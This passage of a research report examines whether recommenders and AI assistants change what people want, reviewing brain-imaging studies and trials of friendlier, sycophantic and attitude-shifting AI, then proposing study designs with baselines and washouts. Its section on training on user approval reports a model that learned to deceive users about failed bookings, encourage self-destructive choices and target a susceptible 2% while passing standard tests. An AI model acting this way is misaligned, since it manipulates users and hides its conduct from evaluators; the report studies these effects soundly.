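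With the pictures present, high scorers showed more activity than low scorers at two of the 34 measuring points. Without the pictures, the groups did not differ at those two points. This looks like cue reactivity, but the evidence is weak. The two *p*-values, 0.034 and 0.019, come straight from the test statistics, with no correction for the number of points. With 34 points, chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05.

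Behaviour didn't follow the same pattern. Students in both groups burst more balloons when the pictures were present, about 10.1 compared with 8.4. The groups didn't differ reliably, although the abstract describes the high scorers as taking more risks. Zhang and Li didn't ask about craving during the task. Bursting balloons measures risk-taking, so even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't have shown that the high scorers wanted the app more.

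Suppose a larger study did find a strong response in heavy users and none in light users. The app might have produced this difference. Or people whose reward systems already responded strongly to short, lively videos might have been more likely to take up the app and keep using it. Or a third factor, such as boredom or stress, might increase both the response and the use. All three explanations predict the same difference between the groups and the same agreement between brain response, watch time and questionnaire. Adding more measures or recruiting more people of the same kind therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right.

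Reviewers of this research reach similar conclusions. Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, found 28 brain-imaging studies of social networking sites, of which only 13 concerned compulsive or problematic use. They report some signs that problematic users have stronger reward responses to social media cues, but a lack of studies following people over time, which could show that the sites cause changes in the brain. The evidence had not changed much by October 2026, when Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, described the brain evidence as largely correlational and the direction of cause as uncertain.

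### Personalised videos and good matching

Another kind of study compares the same people's responses to two sets of videos, so differences between heavy and light users don't affect the comparison. In *Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss brain imaging in which TikTok's personalised videos activated the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in pleasure and motivation. They suggest that this may be the neural basis of short-video addiction, because repeated activation could lead to persistent craving.

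But an accurate recommender will produce a stronger response to personalised videos without changing what anyone wants. If a woman has loved the cello since childhood and the app has learned to show her cello videos, her reward system should respond more to them than to a random selection. It would respond the same way if a friend had picked the videos. The stronger response shows that the videos suit her current preferences. To find out whether the app had shaped those preferences, researchers would need to know how she responded to similar videos before she used it. An app can also find an existing interest and then change it.

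A 2026 experiment also found that watching preferred short videos reduced activity in brain regions involved in self-control (Setionago, 2026, *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds*). Videos that people quickly skipped reduced it much less, according to ThePrint. Despite the alarming headline, the researchers warned against treating the reduced activity as a failure of control. They thought it more likely that passive viewing involves little conflict and so places less demand on these regions.

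### Measuring all three channels in one study

None of these studies measured behaviour, physiology and self-report before and after randomly assigning people to use a recommender. The table shows which parts of this design the closest studies included.

| Study | What chance decided | Behaviour | Physiology | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | The displayed rating | Prices offered for songs | Not measured | Ratings |
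| Allcott and colleagues | The bonus and the option of time limits | Recorded app use | Not measured | Addiction questionnaire |
| Schmitgen and colleagues | Nothing | Not monitored | Brain response to phone pictures | Craving |
| Wadsley and Ihssen, in *The psychophysiology of Instagram* | Which of two articles came first | Screen time, recorded once | Heart rate and skin conductance | Craving, stress and anxiety |

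The Instagram study in the last row covers all three channels, but over a single session. Its 54 participants, all regular users, read a news article, used Instagram and then read another article, for 15 minutes each. During the second article, the researchers sent each participant four Instagram messages but didn't let them touch their phones. Average heart rate fell from 77.5 beats per minute during the first article to 74.1 on Instagram, while skin conductance rose. The researchers interpret this combination as absorbed, pleasant arousal. After participants had to stop using Instagram, their heart rate rose slightly to 75.0 and their skin conductance rose further. They also reported more craving, stress and anxiety than after the first article.

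On average, physiology and self-report both changed when people stopped using Instagram. But everyone went through the phases in the same order, so the effect of stopping can't be separated from the effects of time, boredom and four messages that participants couldn't answer. The changes in heart rate were also unrelated to how problematic people's use was, with correlations of −0.03 and −0.02. All the participants already used Instagram at least daily, so the session could only show how they reacted to an app they had long been using.

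A randomised study of all three channels would also have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers gave 50 people the video app and 50 a neutral version, and the app raised the correlation between two channels from 0.50 to 0.80, as in the earlier model. They would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. The effect estimated from the strongest experiment with a tone and a button press is smaller, and would raise the correlation only to about 0.61. The researchers would need over 600 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. They could easily collect viewing logs and questionnaires from that many people, but Schmitgen and colleagues scanned 25.

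## Judging the evidence from AI assistants and companions

AI assistants influence people mainly through what they write, so researchers can change an assistant's manner without changing the rest of the product. This makes randomised experiments easier to run than with recommenders, whose algorithms outside researchers seldom control. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment so far. About 2,000 people talked to a friendlier or colder version of the same language model for a month. They rated it repeatedly, and at the end they could choose to do something that took up their time, so the trial covers two of the three channels.

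### Wanting and liking

People can keep wanting something as their liking for it fades, as when someone with an addiction keeps seeking a drug while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues asked whether a mild version of this happens to people who use an AI that behaves like a friend.

To measure liking, the researchers asked participants after every conversation to rate how engaging and how likeable the AI was, from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over, which they call separation distress. Before and after the month, they also asked how likely participants were to seek companionship from AI in future. Sadness at an ending is only an indirect sign of wanting, since people can be sad that a holiday is over without planning to book another. The question about future companionship is closer to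 the definition of wanting, but it concerns AI in general rather than the particular model.

### How the researchers dosed friendliness

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. They trained it on thousands of pairs of replies, with one warm reply and one reserved reply in each pair. Adding the vector made the warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely.

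The researchers multiplied the vector by a dose of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. At a dose of 1, the model's replies contained humour, claims of feelings and personal experience, and expressions of interest in the user. At −1 they were formal and impersonal, and at 0 the model was unchanged.

Instructing the model to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can undo an instruction by asking for something else. When simulated users did this, the instructed models' friendliness scores dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's scores moved by less than a quarter of a point.

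As well as making the model friendlier, the dose made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and flatter them. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the trial's effects may therefore come from agreement rather than warmth.

In the main group, 2,028 UK adults talked to their assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a model with or without access to summaries of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

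### What changed over the month

The table compares the average for the two friendlier versions with the average for the two colder ones.

| Measure | Friendlier minus colder versions | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, no clear difference | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points | Fell overall, faster with friendlier versions |
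| Separation distress | +6.0 points | Rose overall, faster with friendlier versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points | Asked only before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Asked only before and after |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, no clear difference | Asked only before and after |

The friendlier versions lost much of their lead in engagingness because people tired of them, but also because people warmed to the colder ones at about the same rate. Separation distress meanwhile went up. This is the pattern one would expect if wanting and liking were coming apart, although most of the rise in distress came in the final week. By then the participants were about to lose the AI for good, so the same question was about a bigger loss. (Studies of cue reactivity after a break from the phone have a similar difficulty.)

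The intention to seek AI companionship is better evidence of an induced preference shift. Kirk and colleagues assigned people to versions of the AI at random and accounted for their earlier answers. A single session with a friendlier version had no clear effect on this intention a month later, so the change seems to need repeated exposure. The change was largest at a friendliness dose of 0.5. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a dose of 0.28, not far below that peak. However, this evidence compares kinds of AI with each other, so the colder versions might have put some people off companionship instead of the friendlier ones attracting them.

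Beliefs about AI also changed. People with the friendlier versions placed their AI 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems. So some people may just have come to see AI as a source of the company they already wanted.

### Who said goodbye

People may give the ratings they think researchers want, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the month-long group, 44% said goodbye. Those who did had an average separation distress score of 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left immediately.

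Self-report and behaviour therefore agreed. If distress scores had a standard deviation of about 30, the gap would correspond to a correlation of 0.49, almost the same as the 0.50 in the earlier model before anyone had used the video app. A developer could reasonably conclude that these people were attached to the AI, but none of them were attached a month earlier, because they had not yet talked to it. At most, they arrived with a readiness to become attached or a habit of saying goodbye politely.

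Time with the AI probably made people more likely to say goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-session group. Few people can have grown attached in one session, so politeness or curiosity presumably explains most of that 28%. The difference between the groups is suggestive, but people weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month of them, and those who stay in a study for four weeks may also take endings more seriously.

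The AI's friendliness, however, was randomly assigned. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version but also fairly common with the coldest one, so the averages for the friendlier and colder versions did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.387). Not all of these goodbyes were affectionate. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% of people felt more negative towards it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The two channels agreed about which people were attached, but not about which versions of the AI produced the attachment.

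The difference in friendliness also accounts for little of the agreement across people. A gap of 6 points between two groups of equal size adds 9 to the variance, which is 1% of the total if the standard deviation is 30. Nearly all the agreement must come from differences among people who used similar versions. Some of them may have reacted more strongly to the month of conversations, and others may have scored high with any AI on the first day, but the correlation is the same in both cases.

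### Bodily measures of talking to an AI

The trial included no physiological measure, and smaller studies don't make up for its absence. *Empathetic Conversational Agents*, a 2025 experiment, compared people's responses to a neutral and an empathetic virtual agent. People had larger skin responses to the empathetic agent, and their heart rate variability differed between the two agents on almost every measure. Scalp recordings of brain activity showed no reliable difference, but talking may have disturbed the recordings. Some participants also mentioned feeling nervous with the empathetic agent, so the skin responses may have had little to do with enjoying its company.

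Attachment takes longer than one conversation to develop, so wearable sensors are appealing because they can record people for weeks. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), 30 people used a stress-management chatbot for several weeks and wore a ring that recorded their heart rate. Their hearts beat more slowly during conversations, and their daily heart rate fell slightly over the study. *MEM-STRESS* attributes neither change to the chatbot. People presumably sit still while they type, which could explain the slower heart rate during conversations. A slower heart rate is also more a sign of calm than of wanting to come back.

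### Four combinations of wanting and liking

Kirk and colleagues also fitted two trends for each person, one for liking and one for wanting, and grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Suppose a developer trusts a change in preference only if wanting and liking move in the same direction. This check would flag 37% of participants: the 23.0% who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependency, and the 13.8% who liked the AI more without wanting it more. A developer probably has the least reason to worry about the second group.

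The larger problem is the 45.2% whose wanting and liking both rose. Some may have found a pleasant way to spend ten minutes, and others may have acquired a desire they would never have had without the AI. The check passes all of them, and it would also have passed people in the early stages of an addiction, when a drug is still enjoyable.

These percentages can't show how many of the changes the AI caused, because everyone in the table talked to an AI for a month. Only differences between randomly assigned versions can show that. The friendlier versions raised the odds of the dependency pattern by 28% compared with the colder ones, which means about one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version. Among people who used a friendlier version and discussed personal matters, there was one additional person for every 11, compared with people who discussed policy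 with a colder version. Both figures depend on sorting people by the direction of a trend, however small, so noise alone will have put some people in the wrong cell.

The two trends were also only loosely related. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking in 59%, so if they had been independent, both would have risen in about 40%. Both actually rose in 45%, which isn't much higher. Both were also measured only by self-report.

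### Training on users' approval

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of single conversations. In the trial, the friendlier versions had their largest lead in single conversations, so such ratings overstate how engaging people will find a friendly model later on. A developer who relied on them would choose a friendlier model, which would increase users' separation distress and demand for AI companionship even if the developer didn't intend this.

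Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training continues. They started with a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave it a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on this feedback and collected more, until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

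Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to earn approval. It encouraged users who wanted to do something self-destructive, left out the risks when users were undecided, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour. The model learned to identify them from background information in the conversation and continued to treat the other 98% properly.

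This would be very hard to notice in an average. In the earlier model, where preferences start with a variance of 1, suppose an assistant raised the preference of 2% of its users by three units. The average preference would rise by only 0.06, and the correlation between channels would rise from 0.50 to 0.54. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

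The users were simulated, though, and the researchers wrote susceptibility into their background descriptions, which made susceptible users easier to recognise than they might be in real life. Most of the behaviour also worked without changing what anyone wanted. The users in the self-destructive cases already had the desire, and the booking customers acquired a false belief. Only the undecided users moved towards something new, in a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The experiments are good evidence that training on approval can teach a model to exploit an influence incentive selectively, but they don't show how easily real people's preferences would change.

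### Assistants that take the user's side

Sycophancy already occurs in widely used AI models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 such models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments on how this affects people in a quarrel. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI that either took their side or didn't.

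Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues also had a rough behavioural measure, the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of the letters written after a non-sycophantic reply, but only 50% of those written after a sycophantic one. So stated willingness and the letters changed in the same direction after a single exchange. A researcher who met the sycophantic group only afterwards would find that the two measures agreed, and might conclude that these people had always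 been reluctant to apologise.

The AI may have changed what people believed rather than what they wanted. A woman who still wants to be fair to her sister won't apologise if the AI has convinced her that her sister was at fault. The experiments also had no neutral AI, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical AI making people more apologetic than they would have been without it.

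Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by using a second model to remove affirming language from the neutral AI's replies. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The three AIs had the same instructions on tone and style, so friendliness shouldn't explain the results, as it could in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

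Participants generally still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. With the sycophantic AI, they were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), yet they reported spending as much time with other people as before. If time with friends is the behavioural measure and satisfaction the self-report, the two measures diverged, and a check for agreement might flag the change. This is encouraging, but the measures could easily agree again if people eventually spend less time on company they enjoy less.

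The group without an AI is of limited use here. Its members filled in only the first and last questionnaires, while people with an AI answered a weekly question about where to seek advice. The question in the first questionnaire was also about chatbots in general, not the one participants went on to use. Ibrahim and colleagues can therefore say how sycophancy changed the preference compared with neutral replies, but not how using any AI for three weeks changed it.

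Their participants felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral AIs as the weeks went on, whereas in the earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues this feeling declined. The topics may explain some of the difference, since half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed government policy. The studies also used different models and questions. It is too early to say that people generally come to like an AI less while wanting it more.

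In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three AIs without labels and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose how their assistant talks to them would therefore do little to reduce sycophancy, and developers would be wrong to treat these choices as evidence of good advice.

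### Dependence and companionship

Studies of dependence on chatbots are harder to interpret, partly because lonely people may use chatbots more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or voice, but not the amount of use. Compared with open-ended conversation, personal topics made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics increased reliance on the AI by 8.6 points, but they compared personal topics with policy debates. Their reliance questions also included whether people had acted on the AI's advice, which is easier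 with advice about sleep than about taxation.

According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers measure dependence on chatbots by adapting questionnaires about social media and phones or writing their own, and some of these may confuse emotional dependence with needing a useful tool. A programmer who would struggle to work without an AI assistant isn't necessarily emotionally attached to it. A discriminant check could show whether a questionnaire distinguishes emotional dependence from practical need.

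Without a comparison group, a change over time doesn't show that using AI caused it. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found an 18% rise in withdrawal-related dependence in one group of participants. In another group, it found an 18% rise in feeling unable to cut down, which did not appear in the first group. The study tested several kinds of dependence, so one or two such results could be due to chance, and neither is a difference between groups.

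People who stop using a product can also drop out of the data. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice and analysed the 331 who returned and were still using chatbots. The share who described their use as at least partly companionship rose from 52% to 66% (173 to 217 people). Some of them may have come to want companionship through using the chatbot. But users who disliked it were more likely to have stopped and so been left out of the analysis, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The survey also links lasting companionship use with lower well-being through less contact with other people, but low well-being or isolation could instead have led people to use chatbots for companionship.

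Some studies have also found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better emotional and general well-being than students without the app. Kirk and colleagues found no such gain from friendliness, but they used a general-purpose model. Their comparison of friendlier and colder versions would also miss any benefit that both provided.

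An app can benefit people and also change what they want. A student may be glad of an app that has led her to want a conversation every evening, and she may now want these conversations because they have improved her mood.

### Writing assistants that shift attitudes

An assistant can also influence people while they write. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and others in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues. Some saw phrases suggested by a language model that the researchers had set to favour one side. In the first experiment, on standardised tests in schools, these people's attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided.

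Information alone can't explain the shift, because people who read the model's arguments as a list before writing changed their attitudes less. About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, yet their attitudes shifted too, an effect Scientific American also reports. So a developer can't rule out influence by counting accepted suggestions.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers with an opinionated assistant put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and developing the assistant's. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion has to think about it, and she may not return to her own idea. People may also adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written, as they seem to do after making a choice, or infer their attitudes from it. Each of these effects would tend to make an essay agree with a questionnaire completed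 afterwards.

Weeks before the writing task in the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the model's side, while people who wrote without them didn't. This is stronger evidence than most studies of assistants provide, because it includes a measurement from before the influence and a randomly assigned group without it. However, the researchers measured attitudes to policy, which mix beliefs about consequences with preferences between them, and they didn't test whether the shift lasted.

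Asking the participants would not have revealed the influence. Most considered the suggestions balanced and denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. Warning them about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it immediately afterwards, didn't reduce the shift.

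## Testing whether a preference was there before the system

Any test of whether a preference existed before a system needs a baseline, a comparison group, and a washout, which is a period without the system after which researchers measure the preference again. The second writing experiment had a baseline and a comparison group but no washout. In the full procedure, researchers name the preference and a date, measure every channel before first use, randomly assign people to the system or an alternative, measure again, take the system away, and measure a last time.

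### Naming the preference and the date

A team learns more by testing for a preference between activities that people already know than by testing whether they wanted a particular video app or some entertainment in the evening. Nobody can want the app before hearing of it, so the team would conclude that the app created that preference in every user. If the team tested for wanting evening entertainment, it would conclude that the app created nothing, because nearly everyone wants some already. For the woman with the video app, the team might write: "On 1 March, before installing the app, she preferred watching short videos in the evening to listening to audiobooks." The team should write this description before collecting any data, because it will later be tempted to choose the one that gives the more welcome answer.

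Researchers also need to give all participants, including those who will never use the app, the same description of what it offers before the first measurement, so that learning about an option, such as the cello lessons, isn't mistaken for forming a new preference.

The channels then have to measure the preference the team has named, which is difficult. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, from 579,114 respondents. On average, two measures correlated at only 0.17. They agreed more when both concerned the same area of life, such as gambling or driving, and unreliable measurement explained less than 1% of the differences in agreement. If a viewing task, a skin sensor and a questionnaire hardly agree at baseline, they may well be measuring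 different things, and the team should resolve this before going on.

### Measuring every channel before first use

Before people have the app, there is no watch time to record and its icon means nothing to them. The behavioural measure therefore has to be a task that works equally well before and after they get the app, such as choosing between video clips and audiobook chapters from a fixed set that the recommender didn't select. Sensors can record responses to pictures from the same set, and the questionnaire can ask about the same activities. Logs from other apps on the phone are easier to collect, but they only record choices among what those apps offered.

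A single measurement is often too noisy. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites two rules of thumb. Two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher, and two uses of one measure a week or two apart should correlate at 0.8 or higher. In the earlier model, the two channels correlate at 0.50, which just meets the first threshold. One channel used twice also correlates at 0.50 if its errors are independent each time, which is below the second. Averaging four days' scores for each use would cut the error variance to 0.25 and raise the correlation between uses to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80.

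Asking people what they want can influence what they want, which is a drawback of repeated measurement. To check for this, researchers can leave a random part of each group out of the baseline measurement and see whether those people score differently at the end from the rest of their group.

A baseline also comes too late for many people. Kirk and colleagues took a baseline before the first conversation, but 33% of their participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Their baseline may include shifts that earlier AIs caused. Researchers can at least analyse newcomers separately.

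### Choosing what the comparison group gets

The unexposed group can go without the app or use a neutral version of it. Having them go without it measures the effect of the whole product, but people will fill the time with something else, and if that is a rival video app, the comparison is nearly useless. A neutral version, with the same clips in random order, keeps the format and screen time similar, which isolates the effect of the recommendations. But short clips may form a habit in any order, and then the comparison will understate what the app did. Researchers who can run three groups can estimate both effects.

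A large service can also vary what it recommends. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from everything else. The researchers wanted to validate a model of how recommendations affect viewing, but a team could use the same design to see whether people keep a taste for a category after the extra exposure ends.

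When random assignment goes wrong, the first sign is usually that the groups differ at baseline by more than chance would explain. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a video platform ran an eight-day experiment in which 10% of its users got a feed that sometimes promoted short reminder videos by celebrities late at night. The researchers checked that treated and untreated users matched before the experiment, and followed 200,000 of them before, during and after it. Platforms can easily measure the behavioural channel this way, but they have to recruit people to measure the other two.

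Participants also don't always stick to their assigned version. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed, and about 85% said they had mostly or always used the one they were assigned. The researchers compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they had used it. This tends to make the estimated effect too small, but comparing only those who complied could be worse, since people who put up with an unwanted feed may differ from people who don't.

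### Measuring again and taking the system away

The second measurement should use the same tasks as the first and take place on the same dates in every group. Preferably, it should not come straight after a session with the app, when a cheerful clip might affect all three channels. Researchers should follow everyone, because if they follow only people with low baseline scores, those scores will tend to rise through noise alone.

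Everyone then stops using the app or its neutral version. If this washout lasts only three days, people may mostly be reacting to missing the app, as in the study where brain responses to pictures of phones rose after a break. If it lasts six months, their tastes will have drifted and many will have left the study. It is therefore better to measure at least twice, perhaps after one week and again after six weeks. In the experiment in which people were paid to use their phones less, the effect shrank between the first three weeks after the payments and the next three, which a single measurement would not have shown.

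Taking the system away from existing users to see whether their preferences return to what they were can miss the system's effect. In the seven-week experiment on X, which 4,965 people completed, switching the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed moved their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for users of the algorithmic feed moved their attitudes by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A team that had run only the second comparison would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect on attitudes.

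Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Even the chronological feeds of those who switched now contained 60% more posts from such accounts. So a washout should remove both the system and what it leaves behind, such as followed accounts, playlists and notifications.

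This evidence has two limitations. Users had chosen their original feeds, so unmeasured differences between the two groups could explain why only one changed. The attitudes also included beliefs about current events. But whatever explains the result, if a shift outlasts the washout, people who lose the system will look as if it had never affected them. Only a baseline or an unexposed group can reveal the shift.

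A shift that disappears during the washout is also ambiguous. It may have been a mood or other error that the channels shared, or a real craving that faded without regular use.

### Comparing the channels before and after

Suppose again that the baseline preference and each channel's error have variance 1, and that the app adds an unrelated shift of variance 3. After a month, any two channels correlate at 0.80 among people who used the app and at 0.50 among people who didn't. If researchers also took measurements before first use, they can correlate one channel's earlier score with a different channel's later score. The two scores share only the baseline preference, so their covariance is 1. Among users, the earlier score has variance 2 and the later one variance 5, so the correlation is 1/√(2 × 5) = 0.32. Among non-users, it is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.50. Users' later scores therefore correlate more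 strongly across channels than non-users' do, but less strongly with scores from before first use.

The two channels should be different because a channel tends to repeat its own errors. Someone with reactive skin in March will still have it in April, which would raise the correlation whether or not her preference had changed.

Comparing the covariances gives the share of the current agreement that the app produced. Two channels have a covariance of 4 in the exposed group and 1 in the unexposed group, so the app induced three quarters of the variance they share. This fraction describes differences between people in the group, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the woman's own desire comes from the app. The comparison also requires the same units in both groups, which is easy with minutes but harder with rating scales, because the app may have taught people to use the scale differently.

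The before-and-after correlation helps with a problem from the earlier model, in which quite different changes all produced the same agreement of 0.80.

| What changed | Correlation between channels afterwards | Covariance between channels afterwards | Correlation between one channel before and another after | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | Same |
| Preferences shifted, unrelated to baseline | 0.80 | 4 | 0.32 | Same |
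| Everyone's distance from the mean doubled | 0.80 | 4 | 0.63 | Same |
| Errors shrank | 0.80 | 1 | 0.63 | Same |
| Channels came to share an error | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.50 | Same |
| Everyone moved toward one point | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 | Up by 2 |
| Everyone's preference rose by 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | Up by 2 |

No two rows are the same, so in principle researchers could tell these changes apart. But the shared-error row would have the same figures if preferences had really shifted with a variance of 0.6 and each channel's separate error had shrunk to 0.4. Correlations can't distinguish an influence on what people want from an influence on all three measures of it. To do that, researchers have to change the suspected cause, such as by removing the red notification badge, and see whether the scores return to normal.

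The last row shows why the test must also compare means. If exposure raises everyone's score by the same amount, the correlations stay the same, but researchers can detect the rise by comparing average scores with those of the unexposed group.

### How many people the test needs

Researchers need about 320 people per group to detect the difference between a before-and-after correlation of 0.32 in one group and 0.50 in the other, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. If they average the three channels on each occasion, the correlations become 0.42 and 0.75, and about 60 people per group are enough, provided that the errors are independent.

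Small shifts in preference are much harder to detect from correlations than from means. Training with a tone and a button press raised people's preference for a snack by roughly 0.32 on the model's scale. If the gain also varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.32, the before-and-after correlation would fall only from 0.50 to 0.49. Detecting that drop would take about 62,000 people per group, compared with about 310 for the average gain. A team that expects a small effect should therefore rely mainly on means, although it will learn little about whether the effect is concentrated in a few people.

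An experiment as large as Netflix's could detect either, but only in viewing logs. For the other channels, a reasonable compromise is to send everyone the questionnaire and give sensors to a random subset. If the team has only enough sensors for 50 people per group, it should say which shifts it could have missed.

### Users with no record from before

Most people who use a recommender or an assistant never had their preferences measured beforehand, and their memory of what they used to want is a poor substitute. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students whether spanking was an effective form of discipline and, 7 to 11 weeks later, had them read a one-sided text. On a nine-point scale, where low numbers mean a firm belief, those who read a text against their own view moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02. They recalled their original answer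 as 3.58 on average. They had moved by 1.79 points but remembered moving by 0.44, about a quarter as much. A second experiment produced almost the same proportion.

These were beliefs rather than preferences, though Wolfe and Williams cite similar findings for political opinions and for satisfaction with a dating partner. If the woman's memory worked the same way, and her liking for short videos had risen by four points, she would remember a rise of about one. Her recollection would then seem to confirm that she had liked them fairly well all along.

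Records from the time are better evidence of earlier preferences than memories. Purchases, library loans or the history of an older app may show what someone did before using the new one. The new app's log from the first day is close to a behavioural baseline, although the app was already choosing what to show. All of these records measure only behaviour, not the other two channels.

Researchers can also use logs to estimate how people would have changed under a different recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer users' preferences and predict how they would develop under another policy, such as random recommendations. With simulated users, the predictions were almost as good as those of a method that knew exactly how preferences changed. With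 real users, the model depends on an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, and that assumption is part of what a three-channel check is supposed to test. The model may also predict badly for a recommender very unlike those in the logs.

A staggered rollout is usually the best option when a company can still arrange one. Suppose it opens the app in some cities in March and in others in June, choosing the order at random. Until June, people in the later cities form an unexposed group, so their average and covariances approximate what the earlier cities would have shown without the app. Researchers can then estimate the induced shift even if they measured nobody in advance, but they can't calculate the before-and-after correlation without those earlier measurements. If there are only a few cities, a local event could also create a misleading difference between the groups.

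An outage is weaker evidence. It is like a short, unplanned washout, so it shows how people react when the app disappears, but it can miss a lasting shift, as switching off the algorithm on X did.

Researchers can also assign people different amounts of exposure. A steady relation between dose and preference is then hard to explain by coincidence. Assigning the doses matters because people who already want an app use it more. A larger dose does not always have a larger effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the intention to seek AI companionship peaked with a moderately friendly model, so comparing only the unchanged model with the friendliest one would have underestimated the effect.

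### Drift, friends, slow channels and dropout

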